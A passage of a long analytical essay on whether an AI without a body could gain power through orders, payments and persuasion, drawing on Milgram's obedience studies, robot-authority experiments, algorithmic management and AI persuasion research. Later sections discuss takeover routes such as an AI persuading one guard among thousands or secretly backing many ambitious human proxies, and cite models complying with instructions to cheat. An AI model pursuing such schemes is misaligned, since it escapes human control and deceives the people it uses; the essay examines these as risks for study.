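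The firms Macaulay studied behaved well because they wanted to keep doing business with each other, and because purchasing agents and salesmen talk about how firms behave. Macaulay found that lawsuits became more likely once a relationship was over. Car dealers, for example, sued manufacturers that had cancelled their franchises. The firms could have gone to court whenever they liked, so his study doesn't show how they would have behaved if Wisconsin had had no courts.

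The economist Avner Greif studied traders who had much less help from courts. In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders, a group of Jewish merchants from North Africa, sent goods to agents who sold them around the Mediterranean. An agent hundreds of miles away could easily lie about the price or keep the money. Greif concluded from letters that survived in a Cairo synagogue that the merchants kept agents honest by sharing news about them and refusing, as a group, to employ cheats.

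A collective boycott deters cheating because it gives the agent more to lose. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 50 dinars, and each merchant's future business is worth 10 dinars to him. Losing one merchant wouldn't deter him, but if six would all drop him, he would lose 60 dinars, so he does better to stay honest. Around 1055 a rumour spread that Abun ben Zedaka, an agent in Jerusalem, had embezzled a merchant's money. Merchants as far away as Sicily stopped using him, although no court had tried him. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie have since disputed Greif's account, arguing that the letters contain little evidence of collective boycotts and that the traders used courts more than he suggested.

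Even Hobbes gave reputation some weight. He imagined a fool who thinks it reasonable to break a covenant whenever doing so benefits him. Hobbes answered that nobody would knowingly take such a person into an alliance, so the fool would have to survive alone.

An AI without a body could build a reputation, since the merchants built theirs largely by letter. But a reputation has to belong to someone identifiable. Abun ben Zedaka couldn't change his identity when the rumour reached Sicily, whereas an AI agent might open a new account under a new name. Anyone dealing with it would know this and trust it less, unless it would lose something valuable by abandoning its old name. An AI could solve this by trading honestly under one name for years. That would get it suppliers and customers, but they could still refuse its orders, as Macaulay's businessmen could refuse each other's.

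### A gunman and a judge

Hobbes's view makes law look rather like robbery, where people comply because of a threat. H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, attacked this idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If a gunman orders a bank clerk to hand over money, the clerk may be *obliged* to do it, but nobody would think the clerk had an *obligation* to. Hart argued that a theory of law built only on orders and threats can't explain the difference.

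Hart imagined a king called Rex, whose subjects habitually obey him. Rex dies, and his son gives his first order. Nobody yet has a habit of obeying the son, and he has not had time to punish anyone. The judges still treat the order as law, because they accept a rule about who succeeds the king. Hart used the term *rule of recognition* for the rules that officials use to decide what counts as law. Ordinary people may obey the law from fear, habit or any other motive, but officials have to treat this rule as a shared standard and criticise colleagues who depart from it.

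Hart also pointed out that much of the law doesn't consist of orders. The rules about contracts and wills give people the power to create new rights and duties by following a procedure. That is how the printer in Leeds, who can't order anyone around, can have a bailiff sent by filling in a form.

The example of Rex's son supports the case for power through words. He had never ruled, yet his first orders had full effect because officials already accepted the rule that made him heir. If officials came to accept a rule that gave some decisions to an AI, its first decision could have the same effect. But the son could not have made himself heir by giving orders.

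In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) similarly contrasted the law with an armed robber. She wrote that people obey a man with a gun at once and without question, while their support for laws is never unquestioning. Support is less reliable than fear from one moment to the next, but it doesn't require pointing a gun at every citizen.

### When the parties fall out

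Reputation and accepted rules are enough for most dealings between people who want to keep dealing with each other. Three disputes show what happens when people don't want to.

In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and their allies blocked the Russian central bank from using about $300 billion in reserves that it held with them, nearly half its total. Most of the money was at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that keeps records of who owns which securities. Euroclear's staff worked under Belgian law and followed the new rules. Russia had one of the largest armies in the world, but it could not force Euroclear to release the reserves because it did not control Brussels. Russia kept control of the gold in its own vaults.

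In the same month Canada's government used an emergency law against truckers and others who had blocked the centre of Ottawa for more than two weeks in protest at Covid rules. Banks had to freeze protesters' accounts without waiting for a court order, and they froze roughly 280, holding about C$8 million. This put a lot of pressure on the protesters, but it took police officers with horses and tow trucks to clear the streets, over a weekend. In January 2024, long after the banks had unfrozen the accounts, a federal judge ruled that the government had not been justified in using the emergency law. The freeze had worked because bank staff treated the government's order as valid on the day they received it.

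In both cases the money was a digital record, and the government that could punish the record-keepers decided who could use it. Some early cryptocurrency enthusiasts hoped to escape this by having no record-keepers to punish. The DAO, an investment fund with no managers, ran as a program on the Ethereum network, and in the spring of 2016 investors put in about $150 million worth of a digital coin called ether. The program mistakenly sent ether to investors who asked to withdraw it before reducing their balances. On 17 June somebody used a second program that, each time a payment arrived, requested another before the first request had finished. The balance had not yet been reduced, so the fund kept paying. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million.

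A person claiming to be the attacker published a letter arguing that this was not theft, since the fund's terms gave the code final authority. But the code also made the attacker wait a few weeks before moving the ether out of the system, and Ethereum's developers used the time to write a new version of the network's software that moved the ether to an account from which investors could reclaim their share. Most of the people who ran the network installed it on 20 July. A minority objected that this broke the promise of a system nobody could override, and they kept the old record going under the name Ethereum Classic. The attacker still had the coins there, but they were worth far less.

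The police took no part in this decision, so the DAO case doesn't support the claim that physical force always decides. The people who ran the network won because many of them acted together. An AI that relied on code to protect its wealth would be safe from bailiffs, but its wealth would still depend on other people continuing to use the same record.

### Who commands the police?

Defenders of power through words have a strong reply to this objection. Police officers and soldiers have bodies, but they act on orders too. A chief constable doesn't drag anyone out of a building, and the officer who does has usually been sent there by radio. That officer may obey because of a sergeant, a salary or a disciplinary hearing, but each of those involves orders to other people, so the coercion behind an order is itself carried out through orders. Hume made the same point about a despot's guards.

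Hobbes himself accepted much of this. In *Leviathan*, the sovereign's strength is the strength of the subjects, who have given him the use of it. *The Democratic Element in Hobbes's Behemoth* (Creppell, 2003) quotes a blunter remark from Hobbes's history of the civil war, that the mighty owe their power to nothing except "the opinion and belief of the people". Force therefore makes promises binding, but only as long as the people who use it keep their own promise to obey.

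The reply shows that someone can call on force without having any. A frail ninety-year-old shareholder can have a burglar arrested by phoning the police. A limited company is an even better example because it has no body, yet the police will remove intruders from its warehouse as readily as from a private house. A company must act through human directors and employees, but they needn't be strong or own weapons. The fourth premise, that the sender needs nothing else, is therefore right insofar as the sender needs neither a body nor force of its own.

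Officers obey a commander whom other officers recognise, so a claimant whom they all reject cannot command through them. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's parliament, declared himself interim president in place of Nicolás Maduro. More than fifty countries recognised him. The United States gave him authority over Venezuelan government accounts in New York, and his appointees took control of Citgo, Venezuela's oil refining company in America. On 30 April he called on the Venezuelan armed forces to rise against Maduro, but only a few dozen soldiers joined him, and the attempt had failed by the next day. Guaidó could communicate with both American officials and Venezuelan generals, but only the officials accepted his claim to the presidency.

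Orders can also stop being enough for recognised rulers. De Gaulle had beaten the Algiers putsch in 1961 with a broadcast. In May 1968, still president but facing huge strikes and student protests, he left Paris to visit General Jacques Massu, who commanded the French forces in Germany. Arendt argues that he went to ask for support, since he could have sent commands from his desk, and that he made concessions in return. A few weeks later, the government freed Raoul Salan, one of the leaders of the putsch. Historians disagree about whether de Gaulle went to secure the army or had lost his nerve. If Arendt is right, the support behind orders ultimately depends on bargaining between people who need each other. An AI could offer concessions by phone, but this would work only if the generals already thought it was worth bargaining with.

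### Arendt's robot soldiers

Arendt thought that political writers had confused power with violence. She defined power more narrowly than most people do, as the ability of a group to act together. Power therefore needs many people, and it disappears when the group breaks up. Violence needs implements, such as guns, which a few people can use against many. By her definitions, the Ethereum users had power and the bank robber has only violence. An army has both, as long as its members keep acting together.

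She argued that violence can destroy power but can't create it. A gun produces "the most instant and perfect obedience", but only while the gun is there. Governments always have far better weapons than rebels, but this advantage lasts only while soldiers are willing to use them. She notes that in Hungary in 1956 the arms changed hands within hours. A regime that turns to violence because it is losing support tends to lose even more. An invader who has won by force alone will immediately look for local people to govern through, because occupying a country without them is very difficult.

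Like Hume, she concluded that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Slaves always outnumbered their owners, and she thought the owners kept control more by standing together than by using their weapons.

Arendt allowed one exception, which Hume had no reason to consider. Robot soldiers might let one man destroy anyone he pleased at the push of a button, without anybody's support. In 1969 she quoted a prediction that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. The prediction was much too early, but armies now use armed drones on a large scale.

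Roger Berkowitz discusses the exception in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013). He concedes that a tyrant with drones would still need people to build, program and maintain them. But he thinks those people are easier to keep than soldiers, because an electrician who services a drone can justify the job more easily than someone who has to shoot a protester. This seems right, so the number of willing helpers a tyrant needs could fall a long way without reaching zero. It could fall further if AI systems also took over the work of the electricians and officials, as some writers on coups fear.

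Arendt's exception applies to a ruler who already has the machines. A disembodied AI would first have to get control of them, either by hacking their software or through the people in charge, and an army gives its weapons to those its officers recognise.

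## Would people obey orders they knew came from an AI?

The third premise is that people would respond to an AI's orders and payments much as they do to a human's. This is probably close to true for payments, since a plumber can spend the money whoever sent it. It is more doubtful for orders. Armies have so far recognised only human commanders, and when psychologists began testing the limits of obedience in the 1960s, the person giving the orders was human and sometimes left the room.

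### The experimenter on the telephone

Between August 1961 and May 1962, Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, recruited local people for what he told them was a study of memory. Each played a "teacher" who read out word pairs to a "learner" in the next room and then tested him. After every wrong answer, the teacher had to press one of a row of switches, running from 15 to 450 volts, that seemed to give the learner an electric shock. The learner was an actor who received no shocks, but he demanded his release at 150 volts, later screamed in apparent agony, and eventually stopped answering. If the teacher wanted to stop, an experimenter sitting a few feet away told him to continue.

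In *Obedience to Authority*, Milgram reported that 26 of 40 people went up to the maximum of 450 volts, even though the experimenter had no way to punish anyone who refused. In another version, the experimenter gave the first instructions in person, then left the laboratory and gave the rest by telephone. Only 9 of 40 people went to the end. Several kept giving the weakest shock while assuring him that they were raising the voltage. When the experimenter came back into the room, he could often get people who had refused him by phone to continue.

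Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, assembled the results of all 23 versions of the experiment, including several that textbooks seldom mention. These are the most relevant to a commander who isn't there:

| Version | People who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room | 26 of 40 |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded orders | 15 of 40 |
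| Another person presses the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Two other teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Teacher chooses the voltage freely | 1 of 40 |

A recording can't answer objections, yet 15 people followed the recorded orders to the end, compared with 9 who obeyed the experimenter on the telephone. With 40 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that the experimenter on the telephone didn't fail for lack of conversational skill, which is what an AI could most easily supply. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram thought people obeyed in the laboratory partly out of embarrassment, because breaking off felt rude and they didn't want to hurt the experimenter's feelings. People feel less of that embarrassment when they refuse someone over the phone.

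Everyone in the telephone version had also met the experimenter at Yale beforehand. A stranger who only ever phoned would probably have done worse.

In another version of the experiment, almost everyone continued when they only had to read out the words while someone else pressed the switch, so an AI that divides a harmful job into small pieces can expect more help with each piece. Open refusal could weaken its control, since almost everyone in a different version stopped once two other teachers (both actors) had refused. People deciding whether to obey looked at what others were doing, much like officers in a coup.

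### What the participants thought they were doing

It is uncertain how far these percentages measure obedience. According to the British Psychological Society, Hollander and Turowetz studied 91 interviews that Milgram's team recorded straight after the sessions. Just under 60% of the people who had gone to 450 volts said at least once that they had been following instructions, but most doubted that anybody had come to serious harm. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) used an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, the people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average. According to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019), Perry concludes that obedience was less automatic than Milgram claimed and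 rested on "commonsense judgements".

Three researchers defend Milgram in Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*. They reply that his participants overwhelmingly told him they had believed the shocks were real, and that those who obeyed and those who refused reported similar levels of belief. They also count 20 replications around the world, some more faithful than others. Both sides rely on what participants said afterwards about their beliefs, and those who had gone up to 450 volts had an obvious motive to say they never thought the shocks were real.

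If the doubters are right, the 65% figure overestimates how many people would knowingly hurt someone on command. It is less clear that this affects the fall to 22.5%, since people in both versions had the same reasons for doubt.

*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis by David Kaposi and David Sumeghy of 136 recorded sessions. For each shock, the teacher had to complete five steps: read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. Nobody who went to 450 volts completed every step correctly throughout the session. They skipped or spoiled at least one step in 48.4% of the sequences, often by reading the next question over the learner's screams. For people who eventually refused, the figure was 30.6% before they stopped. So the most obedient participants reliably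 pressed the switch but often did the other steps badly, and the experimenter sitting beside them rarely corrected them. A commander giving orders from a distance might get even less careful work.

Critics also doubt that people were responding to orders at all. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* summarizes later work by Burger and colleagues in which people complied less as the experimenter's prompts became more forceful. One explanation is that the participants wanted to help science and continued as long as they thought they were helping. Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, using an online task modelled on Milgram's. In two studies, people continued longer when they thought the research was neuroscience than when they thought it was social science, which presumably seemed less scientific to them. A third study did not replicate the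 result. If this explanation is right, few people would obey an AI that only gave orders, but many might obey one that spoke for a cause they already believed in.

### A small robot and a very dull job

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, adapted Milgram's method to test whether people would obey a machine. Participants did a boring task instead of giving shocks. They changed file extensions from .jpg to .png, supposedly to provide data for a machine-learning system. The experimenters told them three times that they could leave whenever they liked. Participants who tried to leave heard up to four prompts, starting with a request for more data and ending with the statement that the experiment required them to continue.

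About half the participants heard the prompts from a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The rest heard them from a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice. Two of the researchers report in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) that 86% of the people with the human kept going for the full 80 minutes, compared with 46% of those with the robot. The experiment had only 27 participants, so both percentages are rough.

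People argued with the robot and proposed compromises, although the researchers had expected them to more or less ignore it. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken, but they kept renaming files. This is good evidence that people don't dismiss an order just because a machine gives it. But IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* explains that a person in the next room was secretly controlling the robot. The paper also notes that people sometimes shifted authority from the robot to a human. They were, after all, in a university laboratory, where human researchers had told them the robot was in charge.

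*Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports further experiments with robots of different shapes, and with one that participants knew a person was controlling. About half the participants again continued after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed, and suggest that its apparent status matters more. Experiments of this size are only weak evidence that there is no effect, but the results fit the idea that people might obey a disembodied AI heard through a speaker about as often as a robot, if the people in charge introduced it in the same way.

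### Bad orders and good advice

In four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) found that people were consistently less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one (*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*). The result held in the fourth experiment, which had real money at stake. The difference arose partly because people attributed less of a mind to the AI.

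This could be reassuring, if it meant that people are morally on their guard against machines. But they also seem to discount AI's *good* advice. Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, ran six experiments with 1,642 participants, who imagined working for a company. In the first, people said how many hours a year they would give to environmental volunteering. Then a supervisor, either "Manager Wang" or "Algorithm CSD300", recommended 416 hours by email, and they could revise their answer. The researchers measured compliance as

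(final hours − initial hours) ÷ (416 − initial hours),

so that 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means following it completely. The average was 0.67 with the human manager and 0.34 with the algorithm. For someone who had first offered 116 hours, these scores would mean ending up at 317 hours and 218 hours respectively. The difference in this experiment only just reached statistical significance, but people also complied less with the AI in the other five, which included donations to a colleague in trouble and walking for charity.

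Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call evaluation apprehension. People worried less about being judged by an algorithm, even though they were told that it assessed their performance every day. Milgram gave a similar explanation for why people obeyed his experimenter less when he gave orders by telephone. An AI manager might close some of the gap by seeming more human. In the last two experiments, people complied more if they tended to see machines as humanlike or had a more humanlike AI supervisor.

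The machines in all these experiments were fairly primitive. Cormier's robot had a limited stock of responses, and Algorithm CSD300 was little more than a name and a description. People who have spent years taking advice from chatbots might react differently, and a language model can answer objections, which an email from CSD300 can't. But an AI's greater fluency wouldn't necessarily make employees care more about its opinion of them.

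Language models are much more obedient than people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* reports experiments in which people instructed either a human or a machine to report a result on their behalf. When the instruction amounted to cheating as much as possible, the machines overwhelmingly complied, while the humans were much more likely to refuse and report honestly, even though they would have earned more by complying. An AI commander might therefore find it easier to use other AI systems than to recruit human accomplices for an illegal job, as long as the job required no physical work.

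### Taking orders from an app

Millions of people already take instructions from software at work. An OECD survey of over 6,000 firms in six countries, published in 2025, found that 90% of the American firms used at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers automatically, compared with 40% of the Japanese firms. Most of these tools assist a human manager, but drivers on platforms such as Uber get nearly all their orders from software.

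In 2015 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published interviews with 21 drivers for Uber and its rival Lyft. An algorithm offered drivers passengers, and they had about 15 seconds to accept each one. Drivers could lose access to the app if they turned down too many passengers or their ratings fell too low, and they mostly accepted. Ride-hailing apps are a much larger test of obedience to machines than any laboratory has run, and the test has continued for more than a decade.

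The drivers also found ways round the software. One who wanted a break without losing a guaranteed hourly rate parked among other drivers' cars, where the algorithm was likely to send requests to somebody else. In 2019 a Washington television station filmed drivers at Reagan National Airport who agreed to switch off their apps together a few minutes before a flight landed. The software detected a shortage of cars and raised the fare, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. In 2020 delivery drivers near Chicago hung phones in the trees outside a Whole Foods shop, because Amazon's system gave jobs to whoever was nearest and the trees were closer than the car park where drivers waited.

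Like Milgram's participants who lied on the telephone, these drivers gave the commander false data instead of openly refusing. The airport trick also required them to coordinate against the software, which they could do face to face, where it could not listen. The companies could respond by changing the algorithm, and a more capable AI would presumably detect such tricks sooner.

Warehouse workers have less room for this, because their handheld scanners record every item and every pause. In 2019 The Verge obtained a document in which Amazon's lawyer described the system at a Baltimore warehouse. The software tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals, though supervisors could override it. Amazon had fired about 300 people there for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon warehouse workers have described skipping toilet breaks to keep up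 with the required rate.

So software can closely direct and discipline people for years. But a warehouse worker who keeps pace with the scanner is obeying Amazon, which pays the wages and decides what the software requires. In Simon's terms, the software's orders fall within a zone of acceptance that the worker agreed with an employer. If Amazon told workers to ignore the scanner's targets, it is hard to imagine anyone still trying to meet them.

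### An AI in the cabinet

Governments depend more than companies do on people believing in their right to rule. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. The idea had the support of 51% of the Europeans, but 69% of people in Britain were against it. Respondents could express contempt for politicians without consequence, and they did not have to say what they would do if the algorithm raised their taxes.

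In an experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020), 572 people considered how the European Union might decide its budget, with the decision made by politicians, by an AI system alone, or by both together. People thought the AI system alone was illegitimate on all three measures, which were citizens' influence, the process and the results. When politicians and AI worked together, people rated the process and the results about the same as with politicians alone. The politicians' involvement seems to have made the AI system acceptable.

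People's responses to automated bills are better evidence than their answers to surveys. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, in which software compared welfare payments with annual tax records, assumed that people had earned the same amount every fortnight, and calculated debts that many of them didn't owe. According to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people, and about 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million.

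The calculation was crude and nobody would call it AI today. But large numbers of people obeyed its automated decisions, including wrong ones, and newspapers were reporting by early 2017 that a computer was behind the demands. People paid because the letters came from the government, which could take the money from their tax refunds or send debt collectors. The scheme ended after people challenged it in court, and once the government stopped enforcing the debts, nobody had a reason to keep paying.

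Albania went further than any other country in giving an AI a title. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people find documents on the government's website. Albania's National Agency for Information Society developed it with Microsoft. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as the member of his new cabinet responsible for public procurement, and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. A week later the government showed parliament a video in which Diella's avatar defended the appointment, while opposition members protested.

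The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister, but it did not make Diella a minister. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be citizens with the right to stand for parliament. The government did not explain what human oversight the system would have, or what would happen if somebody manipulated it. In October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning digital assistants for his party's members of parliament.

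In December 2025 prosecutors placed the director and deputy director of the agency that had built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Even if an AI can't be bribed, a company that wanted to fix a contract could still try to bribe the people who choose its data, write its instructions and decide whether to use its output.

Diella provides almost no evidence on whether Albanians would obey an AI, because officials who followed its recommendations would be obeying Rama, and anyone who objected to them would complain about Rama. Its appointment does suggest that a prime minister with a secure majority could give an AI a recognised position quickly and easily, and could remove it in the same way.

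### Borrowed authority

In nearly all of this evidence, people are obeying an AI or a simpler machine that acts for an institution. Cormier's robot had a university's authority behind it, and companies' apps have the authority of the companies. The third premise also has to hold for an AI that nobody appointed, which people would have to obey without an institution behind it.

Milgram came close to comparing obedience to an appointed and an unappointed person, though both were human. In one version of his experiment listed by Haslam and colleagues, the experimenter gave an actor posing as a fellow participant the authority to choose the shocks, then left the room. The actor kept raising the voltage, and 11 of 20 people followed him to 450 volts. In another version, the actor had no such authority and suggested raising the voltage on his own initiative, and only 4 of 20 went that far. He appeared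 to be an ordinary participant in both versions, so the appointment seems to have made the difference. But the groups were small, and Haslam and colleagues think the second result probably reflects the lack of a clear direction to increase the shocks.

Chang, Rea and colleagues, in *Designing Authoritative Presence in Social Robots* (2025), point out that robots in earlier obedience studies got their authority from the humans who introduced them. Robots without such an introduction have done poorly. One that asked passers-by to keep a safe distance from each other got no response, and children have abused robots that asked them to move out of the way. Chang and colleagues tested whether a robot could seem authoritative through its behaviour alone. They showed 942 people in Taiwan videos of a robot in a museum and asked them to imagine being the visitor it was talking to. Some saw it hold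 an open-ended conversation and move less predictably, while others saw a more mechanical version. The robot then made four requests, such as filling in a questionnaire or donating 1,000 yen.

People agreed to an average of 3.53 requests with the livelier robot and 3.42 with the mechanical one. The difference is tiny, and agreeing to an imaginary donation costs nothing. People also reported less sense of authority with the livelier robot, so they may just have liked it more. This would fit the University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures*, where the same model of robot was less persuasive as an authority figure than as a helpful peer. Most of Chang's participants explained that they had a right to decide for themselves. Although the experiment was designed to remove the institution, some thought the robot had authority "because it represented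 the museum".

The third premise is therefore partly right about an AI with an institution behind it. People do obey such an AI, often for a long time, but usually somewhat less than they would obey a human in the same role, and they cheat when it can't see them. There is little evidence about an AI that nobody appointed, and most of it suggests that people wouldn't obey. Experiments could test the case in between by putting an AI in charge of a group and then having the humans who appointed it announce that it no longer spoke for them. The experimenters would also have to stop the AI from paying the group, so that anyone who kept following its instructions would be obeying the AI itself and not just working for the money.

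## Could an AI persuade people, or use someone else's authority?

An AI that nobody has given any authority could try to persuade people or pose as someone they already obey. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 people since late 2024. Nobody runs experiments on impersonation at that scale, but criminals do it every day, and police and prosecutors keep records of it.

### Nine minutes of argument

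*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiment. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. In a typical version of the experiment, they ended up about 9 points closer to the AI's side than people who had no such conversation.

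The models in this experiment gained less than one point from information about the person they were talking to, whereas Scott Alexander expected a superhuman persuader to read the hopes and fears of everyone it negotiated with. Instructions to concentrate on evidence helped more. Models given those instructions moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. The researchers estimated that a model combining every technique they tried would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing, though nearly 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, one of the models tested, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

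People's views of candidates they already know well are harder to change. Before the 2024 American election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, assigned participants to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the 2,306 participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shift at two to three points out of 100, about a third of which lasted a month. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, people were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for her, but the experiment didn't measure how anyone actually voted.

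Employees comply less with a supervisor they know to be a machine, but people don't seem to find an argument less persuasive when they know it comes from one. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot introduce itself to some people as a human and to others as an AI. It persuaded both groups equally well, and about as well as real campaign videos did. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that newer models did better than the videos. For example, the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents by 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5.

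However, people have to agree to talk to a chatbot, while a television advertisement reaches them when they are already watching something else. In their 2025 paper, Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by ordinary campaigning. They still thought ordinary methods were much easier to scale up, because campaigns already know how to reach millions of people.

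### Signatures and donations

Agreeing with a statement requires no action, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, gave 14,779 British adults the chance to sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

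The versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not get the most signatures. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly getting sympathisers to act. Cortés also did best among people who already wanted what he was offering. An AI that needed helpers might do better to look for people who nearly agree with it than to try to convert its opponents. But signing a petition during a paid survey takes about a minute and is a much smaller step than joining a coup.

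Human agitators can get signatures too, so the argument for AI power depends on whether AI is better at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed against members of the public, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had paid time to research them and could win up to £1,000. The AI was more persuasive on average than every group, and no individual human had a higher estimated effect.

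The researchers then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI. They let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They also made some of the AI systems write at a debater's length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds per reply | Effect compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points lower |
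| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points lower |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points lower |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | – |

The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from making more claims, since it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one made about 12. On the telephone, an AI would have to talk at roughly a person's pace, so it might lose much of this advantage.

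The AI also beat professional fundraisers at raising real money, though the sums were small. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A ruler needs lasting obedience, so an AI that relied on persuasion would have to keep talking to people, which it could do only if they kept answering.

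### How much a very intelligent speaker can do with words

These models are probably much weaker persuaders than a superintelligence would be. Sceptics reply that intelligence can't overcome every limit on what a speaker can learn and do. A chess program that plays far better than any human would still lose to a mediocre player if it started with half its pieces. An AI in a text conversation learns only what the other person types and can only send text back. It could presumably convince almost anyone of a simple proof in five minutes, but that doesn't mean five minutes of text could also make them murder a relative.

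The sceptics also point out that people often do what someone asks because they want something from that person or would hate to disappoint them. A car salesman, for example, can offer a test drive, and someone who ignores their mother's birthday will have to face her eventually. The same person can close a laptop on a chatbot and feel nothing. Prisons also hold many clever and persuasive people, and very few talk their way out.

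The result with the restricted AI supports this argument, because the same models lost their advantage when they could send fewer words. But the chess analogy fits a single conversation much better than an AI with an internet connection. Such an AI could learn a lot about people before calling or paying them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, note that an AI could run many copies of itself at once. If it needs only one of ten thousand guards to open a door, it doesn't have to be able to persuade any particular guard.

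### Backing a hundred ambitious people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on an online forum, argues that an AI wouldn't need hypnotic powers to take over a country, because humans such as Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler have done it without them. In practice, these men needed much more than oratory. The essay suggests that an AI could pick an ambitious person as its proxy and help them rise. It accepts that such people need luck. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, but an AI could also wait for years, back many candidates at once, and put more effort into the ones who made progress.

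Backing more candidates would raise both the chance that at least one takes power and the chance that one exposes the scheme. If each of 100 candidates had an independent 1% chance of taking power, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If each also had an independent 2% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of exposure would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The chances of success aren't independent in practice, since candidates in the same country would be competing for one position, and a stable government would make all of them fail together. An AI could reduce the risk of exposure by hiding its role from the candidates, who might think they only had an excellent political adviser, but then they wouldn't know that they owed it anything.

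The essay was a reply to a friend who thought that power is roughly an efficient market, in which people notice new tricks and adapt to them. One commenter objected that evolution has shaped human minds for persuading each other much more than for mathematics, so AI would take longer to surpass us at persuasion. Since the 2026 experiments, this objection no longer holds for written arguments between strangers. Another commenter replied that the cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games as well as words, and that the same words have a different effect when a big, frightening man says them. No experiment has tested an AI at anything like that. A third pointed out that if AI made everyone more persuasive, more people would compete for power, and power might end up more evenly spread.

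The hardest step comes after a candidate wins, when the AI might lose control of him as Velázquez lost control of Cortés. A president whom an AI had helped elect would command the police, and could have the AI switched off or replaced with a rival system. He would have a reason to keep listening if he still needed its advice to survive, as a mediocre politician with many enemies might well. But then the AI would be powerful only as long as he was.

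### Orders from a false boss

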